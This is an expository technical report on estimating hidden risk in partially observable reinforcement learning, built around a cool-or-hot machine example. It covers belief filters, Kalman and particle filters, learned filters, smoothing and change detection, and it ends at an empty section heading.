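# Inferring hidden environmental risk in partially observable reinforcement learning

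## What it means to infer a danger that cannot be seen

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from the results of its own actions. Whatever the agent acts on is called the environment. The danger in the environment often depends on a hidden variable, a quantity the agent cannot observe, such as the temperature deep inside a machine or the wind around a drone. The agent receives noisy signals about this variable and has to estimate the danger from them while it continues to act.

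Sometimes the agent simply needs a better sensor, but Murillo-González and Liu (2025) point out in *Situationally-Aware Dynamics Learning* that fitting a robot with every conceivable sensor is impractical. In their example, a ground robot crosses rough country with no means of recognising the terrain. It executes the same command twice from what appears to be the same state, but the resulting changes in its position and heading differ too much for ordinary noise to explain. A shifted load or a worn tyre can have the same effect.

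### The standard model

When the agent can see everything relevant, the usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the environment is in some state *s*. The agent picks an action *a* and receives a reward, a number that rates the result, and the environment moves to a new state *s′* with probability *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*). A policy is the agent's rule for picking actions. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, so an agent that sees the state needs no memory.

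How good a policy is depends on how one combines its rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (Padakandla, 2020) lists the common choices: the total over a fixed number of steps, a sum in which later rewards count less, and the average per step. The figures below are average rewards per step.

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent cannot observe the state directly. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by the four parts of an MDP (states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards), a set of signals the agent can receive, and an observation model. The observation model *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) gives the probability of signal *o* when action *a* has led to state *s′*. The agent's objective is still to get as much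 reward as possible, but it must choose actions based on the signals it receives.

Papers usually cite Åström (1965), *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, for the idea. But Monahan (1982), in *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, credits Shiryaev and Dynkin with the first studies of controlling a random process under incomplete state information, and Drake with the first explicit POMDP. Åström and Aoki then formulated their own versions at about the same time.

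### A machine that is cool or hot

Much of this early work was about machines that wear out. Monahan presents a general two-state version in which an operator who doesn't know whether the machine is in good or bad condition can leave it alone, inspect it or repair it. Machine maintenance is also the worked example in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*. The running example here will be a simpler machine of the same kind.

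The machine has two regimes, cool and hot. A regime is one of a few values of the hidden variable, each of which lasts for many steps. At every step, the machine may switch regime, then a warning light shows or stays dark, and then the agent chooses bold or cautious operation. Bold operation earns 1 per step, but in a hot machine it also causes expected damage of 3. Cautious operation earns 0.4 and causes no damage. Damage is found only at a later inspection, so the agent gets no signal of it while the machine runs.

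| | Cool | Hot |
|---|---|---|
| Probability per step of switching to the other regime | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| Average length of a spell, in steps | 500 | 100 |
| Share of time in the long run | 5/6 | 1/6 |
| Probability that the light shows | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Bold operation, reward minus expected damage | 1 | −2 |
| Cautious operation | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The agent knows all these numbers, and the only thing it doesn't know is the regime. As Monahan stresses, a POMDP normally assumes that the agent knows every element of the model and gathers information only about the present state. This assumption is generous, and real agents often don't know the full model.

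Two blind policies, which ignore the regime, serve as lower baselines. An agent that is always cautious earns 0.4 per step. One that is always bold earns 1 per step five sixths of the time and loses 2 per step the rest of the time, for an average of 0.5. The upper baseline is the oracle, a comparison agent that is told the regime. It runs the machine boldly when cool and cautiously when hot, and earns 0.9 per step. Knowing the regime is therefore worth up to 0.4 per step on top of the 0.5 that the better blind policy earns.

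### Why the newest signal is not enough

The simplest way to use the light is to react to its current state without remembering earlier ones. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls a policy that uses only the most recent observation the naive case, and contrasts it with a policy that uses the whole sequence of past observations and actions. Kaelbling and colleagues illustrate the weakness of the naive policy with a robot in an office building. If the robot acts only on its latest observation, it does the same thing in every corridor that looks the same.

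Sometimes an agent can resolve this uncertainty by remembering a single fact. In a small example from *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2025), an agent in a corridor moves up. It enters the next room if it picked up a key earlier; otherwise it stays where it is. The corridor looks the same in both cases, but an agent that remembers whether it picked up the key knows which will happen.

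The machine is a harder case because no single past signal shows whether it is hot. The light is on for a quarter of all steps, and the machine is cool on most of those because it is cool most of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the machine is hot is 1/3 when the light is on and 1/9 when it is dark. An agent with no memory does best by acting cautiously when the light is on and boldly when it is dark. This earns 0.6 per step, slightly more than the 0.5 from always acting boldly. But when the machine is hot, the light stays dark half the time, and the agent acts boldly on every one of those steps.

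Kaelbling and colleagues note that a memoryless agent can often improve by choosing at random, because it then does not always act the same way in places that look alike. Random choice does not help with the machine, because the agent's actions do not affect the regime or the light, so no bad choice can trap it in a loop. Memory would help. Suppose two agents have both just seen the light come on, but one has seen it on five of the last ten steps and the other on only two. Ignoring the small chance that the regime switched during those steps, the probability that the machine is hot is about 0.65 for the first agent and 0.03 for the second. An agent that used only the newest signal would put the probability at 1/3 in both cases.

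### The belief

An agent can't store an ever-growing history, but it doesn't have to, because it can keep a belief instead. The belief is the probability distribution over the hidden variable, given the agent's observations and actions so far. With two regimes, it is a single number, the probability that the machine is hot. A filter, which is a rule based on Bayes' theorem, updates the belief at every step using the previous belief, the latest action and the latest signal.

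Kaelbling and colleagues call the belief a sufficient statistic. Once the agent has the correct belief, no further data about its past would add information about the present state, so it can discard its history. This is because the next state depends on the past only through the present state and action, and each signal depends only on the state and action that produced it. Old signals therefore help predict the future only through what they reveal about the present state, which the belief already contains. Two agents with the same belief should act alike, even if their histories are very different.

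That argument assumes the agent's model is correct. If the agent computes its belief from wrong switching probabilities, or from a wrong estimate of how often the light shows, the belief no longer fully summarizes the history, and the discarded history may have contained the evidence of the mistake.

An agent can also use its own actions as evidence. Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. Square 3 is the goal, which the agent recognises when it gets there, and the other three look the same. The agent is equally likely to start on any of those three, and it tries to move east twice. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and the agent stays in place if it hits the wall at either end. If it does not see the goal after the first move, its belief over squares 1, 2 and 4 is 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. If it does not see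 the goal after the second move either, the belief is 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74. Both observations were the same and could not distinguish the three squares, yet the agent has become fairly confident that it is on square 4, because a move east from square 2 would probably have reached the goal.

Kaelbling and colleagues grant that an agent may sometimes do well enough by keeping only the most probable state and dropping the probabilities, but not in general, since a good agent must take its own uncertainty into account. In the machine example, when the light is on and the agent has no other evidence, cool is still the more probable regime, by two to one. An agent that acted on the most probable regime would be bold, for an expected reward of 1 − 3 × 1/3 = 0, while a cautious agent would earn 0.4.

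Monahan explains that the sequence of beliefs is itself a Markov process, so a POMDP is equivalent to an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. But even a machine with two regimes then has a continuum of states, one for each probability from 0 to 1. For larger problems, this makes exact solutions very computationally demanding.

### One slow variable in a known environment

In a general POMDP, any part of the state can be hidden. Here we consider the narrower case where the agent observes most of its environment well enough but cannot observe one slowly changing variable. If the agent ignores this variable, the rules of the environment seem to change from time to time. This is a problem for standard reinforcement learning because, as Padakandla explains, its convergence guarantees assume that the transition probabilities and rewards stay fixed.

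Choi, Yeung and Zhang formalized this special case as the hidden-mode Markov decision process in *An Environment Model for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*. It consists of several MDPs that share the same states and actions but may differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. Exactly one MDP is active at a time, and switches between them follow a Markov chain. The paper calls each MDP a mode, which corresponds to a regime in this report. The agent sees the state but not the mode. In the paper's leading example, a lift controller has modes for the morning rush hour, the evening rush hour and quiet periods. The controller sees where the lifts are and which buttons people have pressed, and must infer the mode from the pattern of requests.

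The model requires a small number of hidden modes that change independently of the agent's actions. Choi and his co-authors also expect mode switches to be rare and states to far outnumber modes. Neither condition is required, but both make the model easier to learn.

Any hidden-mode process can be rewritten as a POMDP by treating each pair of mode and state as one hidden state, but the POMDP needs more parameters because it ignores the fact that the mode follows its own simple chain. For *M* modes, *N* states and *K* actions, the hidden-mode model has *N*²*MK* + *M*² parameters and the general one has *M*²*N*²*K*. Choi and colleagues test the hidden-mode model on a road where traffic from two directions shares a single lane. With 3 modes, 8 states and 2 actions, it has 393 parameters, compared with 1,152 for the general model. In their experiments, the smaller model needed less data to become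 accurate, and the general method did not finish in reasonable time with several hundred states. *Solving Hidden-Mode Markov Decision Problems* (Choi, Zhang and Yeung, 2001) reports that a planning method built for hidden modes also uses several orders of magnitude less memory and time than the general POMDP approach.

The cool-or-hot machine fits this model almost exactly. Cool and hot are the modes, the light is the visible state, and bold and cautious are the actions. The timing differs slightly, because in Choi and colleagues' model the next visible state depends on the mode before a switch, while the machine's light depends on the mode after it. Bold operation does not heat the machine, so the switches are independent of the agent. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this independence may not hold in real tasks, in which case the switching probabilities must depend on the agent's actions.

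*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (Corazza, Kaminskyi and colleagues, 2026) studies environments that undergo a single irreversible change, triggered by a hidden temporal pattern, while the agent sees the rest of the state. The method learns the pattern together with the policy, and it matched a full-information baseline in a gene therapy gridworld and a traffic-signal task. Because the change is irreversible, an agent can stop looking for it once it is certain the change has happened. In the machine example, the agent has to keep checking, because the machine cools down again after 100 steps on average and earlier evidence of heat becomes outdated.

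Some dangers change gradually rather than switching between regimes. In the continuous version of the example, the hidden variable is a temperature that follows a random walk, moving up or down at each step by a random amount with standard deviation 0.1. A sensor reads it with an error of standard deviation 1, ten times the typical movement in a step, so one reading is almost no help in telling whether the temperature has just risen. Averaging many readings reduces the error, but the temperature has moved since the oldest ones were taken, and over 100 steps it typically drifts by as much as the error of a single reading. The belief about the two-regime machine was a single probability, but here it is a bell curve over temperatures, described by its centre and width.

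### Three questions that come apart

What the hidden variable is now, when it changed, and what the agent should do are three separate questions. They require different calculations, and an agent can succeed at one while failing at another. They are easy to confuse because a good answer to one often helps with the others.

The belief gives the probability that the machine is hot now, but it does not directly determine when the agent has detected the change. After the machine turns hot, this probability rises and falls with each signal and increases only on average, so no single step in the filter marks the change. Defining a detection delay therefore requires a separate rule for when the agent counts as having noticed. Padakandla calls the moment of the switch a changepoint, and some methods estimate it explicitly. For example, the robot of Murillo-González and Liu runs a statistical test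 for changepoints on its own motion to detect when its situation has changed.

Given the agent's belief, the date of the change is irrelevant to the next action, but it greatly affects the expected damage so far. Suppose an agent has been running the machine boldly and is now certain that it is hot. If the heat began 10 steps ago, the expected damage is 30; if it began 40 steps ago, it is 120. Whoever decides whether to bring the inspection forward therefore needs the date.

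Choosing an action is separate from inferring the danger. Kaelbling and colleagues accordingly split the agent into a state estimator, which maintains the belief, and a policy, which turns the belief into an action. The policy depends on the rewards as well as the belief, and a rough estimate is often enough. The agent should be cautious whether its belief is 1/3 or 0.95, so the signals needed to move from one to the other would not change its choice.

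## Tracking a belief about the hidden variable

The standard rule for updating a belief is the Bayes filter, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) presents as a cycle of prediction and correction.

Before the cycle can start, the designer has to choose whether the hidden variable is one of a few regimes or a continuous quantity, then specify an observation model and a transition model, which gives the probability of each change in the hidden variable over one step. The filter also needs a starting belief. Gammelli and colleagues suggest a best guess, or a uniform distribution if nothing is known. For the cool-or-hot machine, the natural starting belief in "hot" is 1/6, the long-run fraction of time the machine is hot.

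The prediction step moves the old belief *b* forward by one step without looking at the new signal:

*b̄*(*s′*) = Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*), summed over all earlier values *s*.

For each present value *s′*, this adds up all the ways the hidden variable could have got there. The correction step then multiplies each predicted probability by the probability of the signal that arrived:

*b*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) *b̄*(*s′*) / *η*.

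The number *η* is the sum of these products over all values, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. For a continuous variable, integrals replace the sums. Prediction usually makes the belief less certain because the hidden variable may have changed. An informative signal then makes the belief more certain again.

### The two-regime filter by hand

Let *p* be the agent's belief that the machine is hot. A hot machine stays hot with probability 0.99 and a cool one turns hot with probability 0.002, so the predicted belief is

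*q* = 0.99*p* + 0.002(1 − *p*).

The light is on with probability 0.5 in a hot machine and 0.2 in a cool one. The corrected belief is therefore 0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.2(1 − *q*)) if the light is on, and 0.5*q* / (0.5*q* + 0.8(1 − *q*)) if it is off. The agent's action does not appear in these formulas because it affects neither the regime nor the light.

Suppose the belief is 0.05 and the light is on for three steps in a row. The first prediction gives 0.99 × 0.05 + 0.002 × 0.95 = 0.0514. The correction gives 0.0257 / (0.0257 + 0.1897), which is about 0.119. The table continues the calculation for two more steps with the light on and one with it off.

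| Signal | Belief before | After prediction | After correction | Log-odds after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 0.050 | 0.051 | 0.119 | −2.00 |
| On | 0.119 | 0.120 | 0.254 | −1.08 |
| On | 0.254 | 0.253 | 0.458 | −0.17 |
| Dark | 0.458 | 0.455 | 0.343 | −0.65 |

After three warnings in a row, the machine is still more likely to be cool than hot. The belief that it is hot started low, and a short run of warnings is not very strong evidence because a cool machine also shows the light one step in five.

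Prediction moves the belief toward 1/6. The change is small in any one row of the table, but it accumulates. If the light broke and the agent knew to ignore it, prediction alone would shrink the gap between the belief and 1/6 by 1.2% per step, halving it in about 57 steps.

### Evidence in log-odds

The same filter is easier to understand in terms of odds. The odds of "hot" are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log-odds *y* are their natural logarithm, so *y* is zero when both regimes are equally likely and negative when cool is more likely. Veliz-Cuba, Kilpatrick and Josić (2015), in *Stochastic models of evidence accumulation in changing environments*, derive the recursion for two states with unequal switching rates. With the machine's numbers it is

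*y*(new) = evidence + ln[(0.99*e^y* + 0.002) / (0.01*e^y* + 0.998)].

The evidence is the logarithm of the signal's probability in a hot machine divided by its probability in a cool one. Whatever the prior belief, a warning adds ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.916 to the log-odds and a dark step adds ln(0.5/0.8) = −0.470, so about two dark steps cancel one warning. The change in probability does depend on the prior belief. The first warning in the table raised the probability by 0.07 and the third raised it by 0.20.

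Laboratory studies of decision-making use the same form. *Performance of normative and approximate evidence accumulation on the dynamic clicks task* (2019) analyses a task in which an observer hears two streams of clicks, one faster than the other, that swap rates at hidden times. Each click moves the ideal observer's log-odds by the log of the ratio of the two click rates, so the observer can count clicks instead of multiplying probabilities.

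The second term of the recursion is the prediction step. If the machine could never switch, this term would equal the old log-odds, and the filter would add up all the evidence since the start. Switching makes old evidence less relevant, so the term discounts it. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues point out that the discount is much stronger for extreme log-odds than for moderate ones, so the agent's strong beliefs weaken quickly while its weak ones barely change.

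This curvature matters if a designer replaces the exact term with something simpler, such as a linear rule that shrinks the log-odds by a fixed fraction at each step. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues tuned such a rule to have the same resting points as the exact filter and return to them at the same rate. They then compared how often each rule correctly identified the current state after the environment had been in it for a long time. As the evidence available between state changes grew without limit, the exact filter's accuracy approached 1, while the linear rule's levelled off at about 0.84. Other linear rules may exceed 0.84, but this kind of rule falls furthest behind the exact filter in slowly changing environments, which are the ones of interest here.

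People also seem to discount evidence in roughly this way. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015, *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*) found in two tasks that human subjects learned, imperfectly, how often the signal's source changed and made decisions in line with the exact model.

### Why the belief never reaches zero

When the machine stays cool for a long time, the light adds 0.916 to the log-odds on a fifth of the steps and subtracts 0.470 on the rest, an average change of −0.193 per step. Without the prediction step, the log-odds would keep falling. But as the belief gets smaller, the 0.002 chance that the machine has just turned hot becomes larger relative to it, so prediction raises the log-odds by more. The two effects balance at a belief of about 0.009, and the actual belief moves up and down around this level as the light turns on and off.

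If the light stayed dark from then on, the belief would not fall to zero. It would settle at 0.0033, where each prediction raises it by as much as the next dark step lowers it.

This floor keeps the agent responsive to new warnings. An agent that assumes the regime never changes, and starts with a belief of 1/6 in "hot", has a belief of about one in a billion after 100 cool steps with 20 warnings. It would then take 23 warnings in a row to bring that belief above one half. An agent with the correct filter, starting from 0.009, needs only five.

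The belief has a ceiling for the same reason. In a long hot period, the average evidence is +0.223 per step, and the chance of cooling offsets it once the belief reaches about 0.96. If the machine could heat up but never cool down, nothing would offset the evidence and the ceiling would disappear. Veliz-Cuba and colleagues note that the recursion then becomes a standard model for detecting a single change, which is the problem an agent faces when its environment changes irreversibly.

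### A drifting temperature

The machine's temperature drifts at each step with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1. The exact filter for this case is the Kalman filter, which applies whenever the hidden variable changes linearly, the signals depend on it linearly, and all the noise is Gaussian (follows a bell curve). The belief is then always a bell curve too, so the agent only has to store its centre *m* and its variance *V*, the square of its standard deviation.

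The derivation needs two facts about bell curves that Gammelli and colleagues use. The sum of two independent Gaussian variables is Gaussian, and their variances add. So the prediction step leaves the centre where it is, because the temperature is as likely to rise as to fall, and increases the variance from *V* to *V* + 0.01. The second fact is that the product of two bell curves is proportional to another bell curve, and the inverse variances add. The correction step multiplies the predicted belief by the observation model, which has variance 1, so

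1 / *V*(new) = 1 / (*V* + 0.01) + 1.

The new centre is an average of the prediction and the reading *z*, weighted by inverse variance. This simplifies to

*m*(new) = *m* + *K*(*z* − *m*), where *K* = (*V* + 0.01) / (*V* + 1.01).

*K* is the Kalman gain, the fraction of the difference between the actual and predicted readings that the agent adds to its estimate. *K* is small when the sensor is noisy, so the estimate changes little, and large when the temperature may have changed a lot since the last step.

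An agent that knows nothing about the temperature at first has a very large *V*, so its first gain is almost 1 and its estimate moves almost all the way to the first reading. Its next gains are about 0.50, 0.34 and 0.26. If the temperature were constant, the gains would be exactly 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the estimate would be the ordinary average of all readings. Sabatini (2026), in *Is the sample mean a Kalman filter in disguise?*, describes the sample mean as a Kalman filter with no drift. Adding drift keeps the gain from falling to zero.

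To find where it settles, compare the formulas for *V*(new) and *K*. Because the sensor's variance is 1, they are the same number, so in the steady state *V* = *K*. Substituting this into the formula for *K* gives *K* = (*K* + 0.01) / (*K* + 1.01), or

*K*² + 0.01*K* − 0.01 = 0.

The positive solution is *K* ≈ 0.095. The steady error therefore has variance 0.095 and standard deviation 0.31, less than a third of that for a single reading. The estimate is about as accurate as the average of ten or eleven readings of a constant temperature. A reading two degrees above the estimate raises it by only 0.19 degrees, and each reading loses half its weight after about seven more steps. Because the estimate responds slowly, it lags behind a real rise in temperature.

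The agent can turn this belief into a probability of danger. If the machine is unsafe above some limit and the estimate is half a degree below that limit, the limit is 1.62 standard deviations above the estimate, so the probability that the machine is already unsafe is about 5%.

The formula for *V* does not contain the reading, so the agent can calculate in advance how uncertain it will be at every step. But this also means that even a very surprising reading leaves its stated uncertainty unchanged. In the two-regime filter, by contrast, a few warnings in a cool period can take the belief from near-certainty to an even chance.

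### Regimes or a continuous variable

The choice of model depends first on how the hidden variable changes. *State-space models*, a set of teaching notes, contrasts a level that makes a few abrupt jumps with one that follows a random walk. If a pump either runs or fails, the danger jumps, and a model with discrete regimes is appropriate. If dirt slowly clogs a filter, the danger drifts. A Kalman filter tuned to small drifts treats a sudden jump as a run of bad readings, so its estimate adjusts only gradually, whereas a two-regime filter cannot represent a machine halfway between cool and hot.

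Regimes also let the belief have more than one peak. In Gammelli and colleagues' example, a robot that has just started up in a building may not know which corridor or floor it is on. A single bell curve would put probability on the space between the candidate locations, where the robot certainly is not. The same can happen with danger. If the machine is at either 20 or 80 degrees, a bell curve centred on 50 gives the highest probability to a temperature the machine does not have.

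A continuous variable gives the degree of danger and needs fewer parameters than a set of regimes. The temperature model has only two parameters, the size of the drift and the size of the sensor error. A model with ten regimes has 90 free switching probabilities, and many of the switches may be so rare that the designer has little data on them.

A histogram filter divides a continuous variable into narrow bins and treats each bin as a regime. The belief can then have any shape, and the calculation is the same as for two regimes but with longer sums. Tracking the machine's temperature this way takes little computation, since a range of 20 degrees in bins of 0.1 needs only 200 probabilities, but tracking three such variables together needs 8 million.

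### When exact filtering is too costly

The computation needed for exact filtering grows quickly with the number of hidden variables. Twenty interacting machines, each either cool or hot, have about a million joint states. For continuous variables, exact formulas exist only in special cases, such as the one the Kalman filter handles.

If the only difficulty is that the equations are nonlinear, the agent can often keep a bell-shaped belief. The extended Kalman filter replaces each curve with a straight line near the current estimate. The unscented Kalman filter passes a few chosen points through the true equations and fits a new bell curve to the results. According to Gammelli and colleagues, the extended filter works well when uncertainty is small, and the unscented filter is worth the extra computation when the curvature is strong or the slopes are hard to compute. Neither filter can represent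 a belief with two separate peaks.

A particle filter represents the belief by a set of samples, called particles, each of which is a guess at the full hidden state. At each step, the agent moves every particle at random according to the transition model and gives it a weight equal to the probability of the new signal under that guess. It then draws a new set of particles from the old one, with replacement, in proportion to the weights, which tends to copy good guesses and drop bad ones. The share of particles in a region approximates the probability that the hidden state lies there, and the approximation becomes exact as the number of particles grows. Gammelli and colleagues say that about a thousand particles are enough to be useful in many applications.

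Without redrawing, almost all the weight would end up on a few particles, and computation on the rest would be wasted. But redrawing can also eliminate an unlikely hypothesis by chance. If the belief in "hot" is 0.01 and the agent draws 100 particles, the probability that none of them is hot is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. In the machine example, the loss would not last long, because each cool particle has a 0.002 chance of turning hot at the next step.

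The loss is serious for a very rare fault. If a fault has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring at each step, an agent with 1,000 particles will have a particle enter the fault state only about once every 1,000 steps. If the fault happens in the meantime, all the particles still represent a healthy machine and get the same weight, so the belief does not change even if the signals overwhelmingly indicate the fault. The exact filter would keep a tiny probability for the fault, and a run of strong evidence would raise it.

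*Counter-Hypothetical Particle Filters for Single Object Pose Tracking* (2023) attributes this problem, which it calls particle deprivation, to poor starting guesses or to the randomness of the sampling. A common remedy is to add fresh particles regularly. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) describes a version that adds particles chosen to match the current actions and observations. This restores lost hypotheses, but only if the agent can generate them.

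Thrun, Langford and Verma observe in *Risk Sensitive Particle Filters* that an ordinary particle filter does not account for the consequences of losing a hypothesis. Their example is a failure of the Space Shuttle's engines, which is very unlikely but worth tracking. Their filter samples states in proportion to probability times risk, where the risk of a state is the extra future harm from tracking it badly instead of well. To calculate this harm, they assume that an agent with a good estimate acts correctly and that one with a bad estimate chooses partly at random and partly as badly as possible.

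In the machine example, suppose that the hot state has 20 times the risk of the cool state. If the agent's belief that the machine is hot is 0.01, about 17% of the particles would be hot instead of 1%. To recover the actual probability, the agent has to divide by the risk. Otherwise it would think the machine is hot far too often.

Thrun and colleagues tested the method on two robots. The first worked in an assisted living facility, where it had to keep out of parts of a crowded dining room. After the experimenters moved it to an unknown place, a simple planner that acted on the most likely position crossed the safety boundary 96.1 times on average with the standard filter and 57.4 times with the risk-sensitive filter. The second was a rover with two wheel faults that produced very similar sensor readings. The standard filter still made errors with 100,000 particles, while the risk-sensitive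 filter made practically none with 1,000. The rover result is more striking, but it comes from simulated data, and Thrun and colleagues set the costs by hand.

The method also does less for very rare faults than its motivation suggests. It changes the starting particles and the weights, but it still moves particles according to the ordinary transition model. A particle is therefore still very unlikely to enter a one-in-a-million fault state, although its high risk keeps it from being dropped once it does. A designer worried about such a fault should probably also add particles for it at every step and correct their weights to compensate.

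### Learning the filter's two steps

All the filters so far need a transition model and an observation model. A designer who does not have them can learn them from data and keep the predict-and-correct structure. *Deep Belief Markov Models for POMDP Inference* (Arcieri, Papakonstantinou and colleagues, 2025) does this with three neural networks. The first computes the predicted belief from the old belief and the action. The second computes the corrected belief from the predicted belief and the new signal. The third is the observation model.

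Training uses only the recorded signals and actions, not the true hidden states. It adjusts the networks to maximise a quantity with two parts. The first part is higher when hidden states drawn from the corrected belief make the observed signals more probable. The second is a penalty that grows with the distance between the corrected belief and the belief predicted without the signals. Without this penalty, the correction network could produce whatever states best explained each signal, even if the machine could not have moved between them.

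This design outputs a probability distribution over hidden states, which people can inspect and compare with the exact belief. Recurrent networks are often used for the same purpose, but their internal state has no fixed meaning. Arcieri and colleagues compared the design's beliefs with the exact ones in a bridge maintenance problem with five conditions, four actions and three possible inspection results. They trained the networks on 500 runs at a time, each 100 steps long, with randomly chosen actions. After a few rounds of training, the networks' beliefs matched the true conditions almost as well overall as the exact beliefs did.

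The accuracy for individual conditions is less reassuring. The exact belief identified the worst condition 99% of the time and the learned one always did, but for the second-worst condition the figures were 7.1% and zero. An operator would most want to catch the second-worst condition, because under the first of the four actions a bridge in that condition moves to the worst one with probability 0.4 at the next step. The signals explain most of the misses, since even the exact belief nearly always missed this condition. Accuracy also counts only the most probable condition, so the belief may still have given the right one a substantial probability.

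No exact belief was available for a second problem, which had continuous variables, so Arcieri and colleagues compared the learned filter with an ensemble Kalman filter, which represents the belief by sample points and was given the true model. The learned filter's estimates were slightly better. Because the equations were nonlinear, the ensemble filter was itself an approximation, so the result does not show that learning beat exact filtering. The learned filter also had some prior information, because its designers specified that the noise was Gaussian.

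The third test, the closest to practice, used a simulator with four track conditions, built from ten years of measurements and maintenance records on the Swiss railway network. The exact beliefs were available here, and the learned ones were worse. Their Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true conditions, which is zero for a perfect match, was 1.28, compared with 0.89 for the exact beliefs. For the second track condition, accuracy was 47.7% with the learned beliefs and 87.5% with the exact ones. The networks assumed a different noise distribution from the simulator's, which made the task harder, but a designer with real data would seldom know the right distribution either.

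Arcieri and colleagues acknowledge another problem with learning without labels. The networks may separate two regimes perfectly but swap their names, because nothing in the training identifies which is which. An operator would need at least a few cases with known conditions to find out which regime is dangerous. None of the three tests used the learned beliefs to choose actions, so we don't know how much the errors would hurt an agent's performance.

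### Filtering and smoothing

A filter estimates the hidden variable's present value from past and present signals, while smoothing estimates a past value using later signals as well. In the worked example, the belief after the third warning was 0.458. Once the next step is dark, the probability that the machine *was* hot at the third warning falls to 0.348. The probability that it *is* hot now is slightly lower, at 0.343, because the machine may have cooled in between.

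More signals can change the estimate much more. If we ignore further switches, five warnings in the ten steps after the third warning would raise the probability for that step to about 0.89, and two would lower it to about 0.11. For the drifting temperature, smoothing with many later readings reduces the standard deviation of the error from 0.31 to 0.22.

The agent can't use this better estimate to choose its action, because the later signals have not arrived yet. Arcieri and colleagues therefore had to change the earlier deep Markov model on which theirs builds. To estimate the present state, the original network reads the signals from the present to the end of the recording, which works for analysing a finished recording but not for controlling a machine. It is easy to use later signals by mistake when evaluating an estimator on stored data, and an estimator with access to the whole file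 will look more accurate than any agent could have been at the time.

Smoothing is still useful for decisions about the past. An inspector who wants to know how long the machine ran hot already has the later signals and can use them. A designer can also use smoothed estimates to learn the switching probabilities from old recordings, then use those probabilities in a filter that runs without smoothing.

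## How late the estimate is after a change

When the machine turns hot, the light comes on more often, but it also comes on when the machine is cool, so the agent needs several steps to detect the change. How many depends on how much evidence each step provides and how often the agent can tolerate a false alarm.

### The information rate

A warning adds 0.916 to the log-odds of "hot" and a dark step subtracts 0.470. In a hot machine the two are equally likely, so the average evidence per step is

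0.5 × 0.916 − 0.5 × 0.470 = 0.223.

This average is the information rate. In general, it is the sum, over all possible signals *o*, of

*P*(*o* | hot) × ln[*P*(*o* | hot) / *P*(*o* | cool)].

Statisticians call the average evidence per step the Kullback-Leibler divergence and measure it in nats. A hot machine takes four or five steps to supply one nat, which multiplies the odds of "hot" by 2.72. A cool machine supplies slightly less evidence against "hot", 0.193 nats per step, so for the same error rate an agent recognises cooling a little more slowly than heating.

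The information rate falls quickly as the regimes become more alike. If the light came on with probability 0.35 in a hot machine instead of 0.5, the difference from the cool machine would halve, but the rate would drop to 0.061, little more than a quarter of its previous value. For bell-curve signals whose mean shifts while their spread stays the same, the rate is half the square of the shift, measured in standard deviations. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) gives an example in which the mean moves by a tenth of a standard deviation, so the rate is only 0.005 nats per step. The change can't be seen in the paper's plot of the signals, and the best detector for that setting raised its alarm about 500 steps late.

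### Shiryaev's problem

Quickest change detection is the theory of when to declare that a change has happened. A detector monitors the signals and stops when it declares a change. Stopping on less evidence shortens the detection delay but causes more false alarms.

Shewhart's early quality-control charts compared only the newest measurement with fixed limits. Like the memoryless agent, they were slow to detect small changes because they ignored all earlier data.

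Shiryaev gave the problem its first exact solution. He assumed that the change has the same known probability of happening at every step, and looked for the rule with the smallest average delay among those that keep the probability of a false alarm below some level *α*. The best rule is to raise the alarm as soon as the probability that the change has already happened reaches a threshold. A threshold of 1 − *α* always meets the false-alarm limit. For the machine, this probability is almost the same as the belief from the two-regime filter, except that Shiryaev's change is permanent, whereas a hot machine eventually cools.

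Suppose the agent has noticed the change once its belief reaches 0.2, where bold operation stops being worth more than cautious operation. Going from 0.01 to 0.2 raises the log-odds from −4.60 to −1.39, a gain of 3.21 nats, which takes about 14 steps at 0.223 nats each. The average time is a couple of steps shorter because the prediction step also raises a very low belief.

The agent gets this speed by accepting many false alarms. When a correct belief has just passed 0.2, the machine is probably still cool. Roughly 70% of these alarms are false, even allowing for the belief usually jumping somewhat past the threshold. A cool machine triggers a false alarm about every 200 steps. That rate may be acceptable if the agent only runs cautiously for a few steps until the belief falls again, but it would be far too high if each alarm stopped the machine and called out an engineer.

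### The CUSUM statistic

Shiryaev's rule needs the probability of a change at each step, which a designer may not know. Page's cumulative sum, or CUSUM, does without it. The detector keeps one number *W*, which starts at zero, and updates it with each signal:

*W*(new) = max(0, *W* + evidence).

The evidence is the same log-likelihood ratio as before. The detector raises the alarm when *W* reaches a threshold *h*. If the light is dark, on, on, dark and then on, *W* is 0, 0.92, 1.83, 1.36 and then 2.28.

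Like the prediction step in the filter, the floor at zero prevents a long cool period from building up a deficit that evidence of a later change would first have to offset.

*W* is the total evidence for "hot", counted from whichever starting step makes it largest, or zero if no starting step gives a positive total. The most likely first hot step is therefore the one just after *W* was last at zero, so CUSUM estimates when the change happened as well as detecting it.

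### The bound of Lorden and Lai

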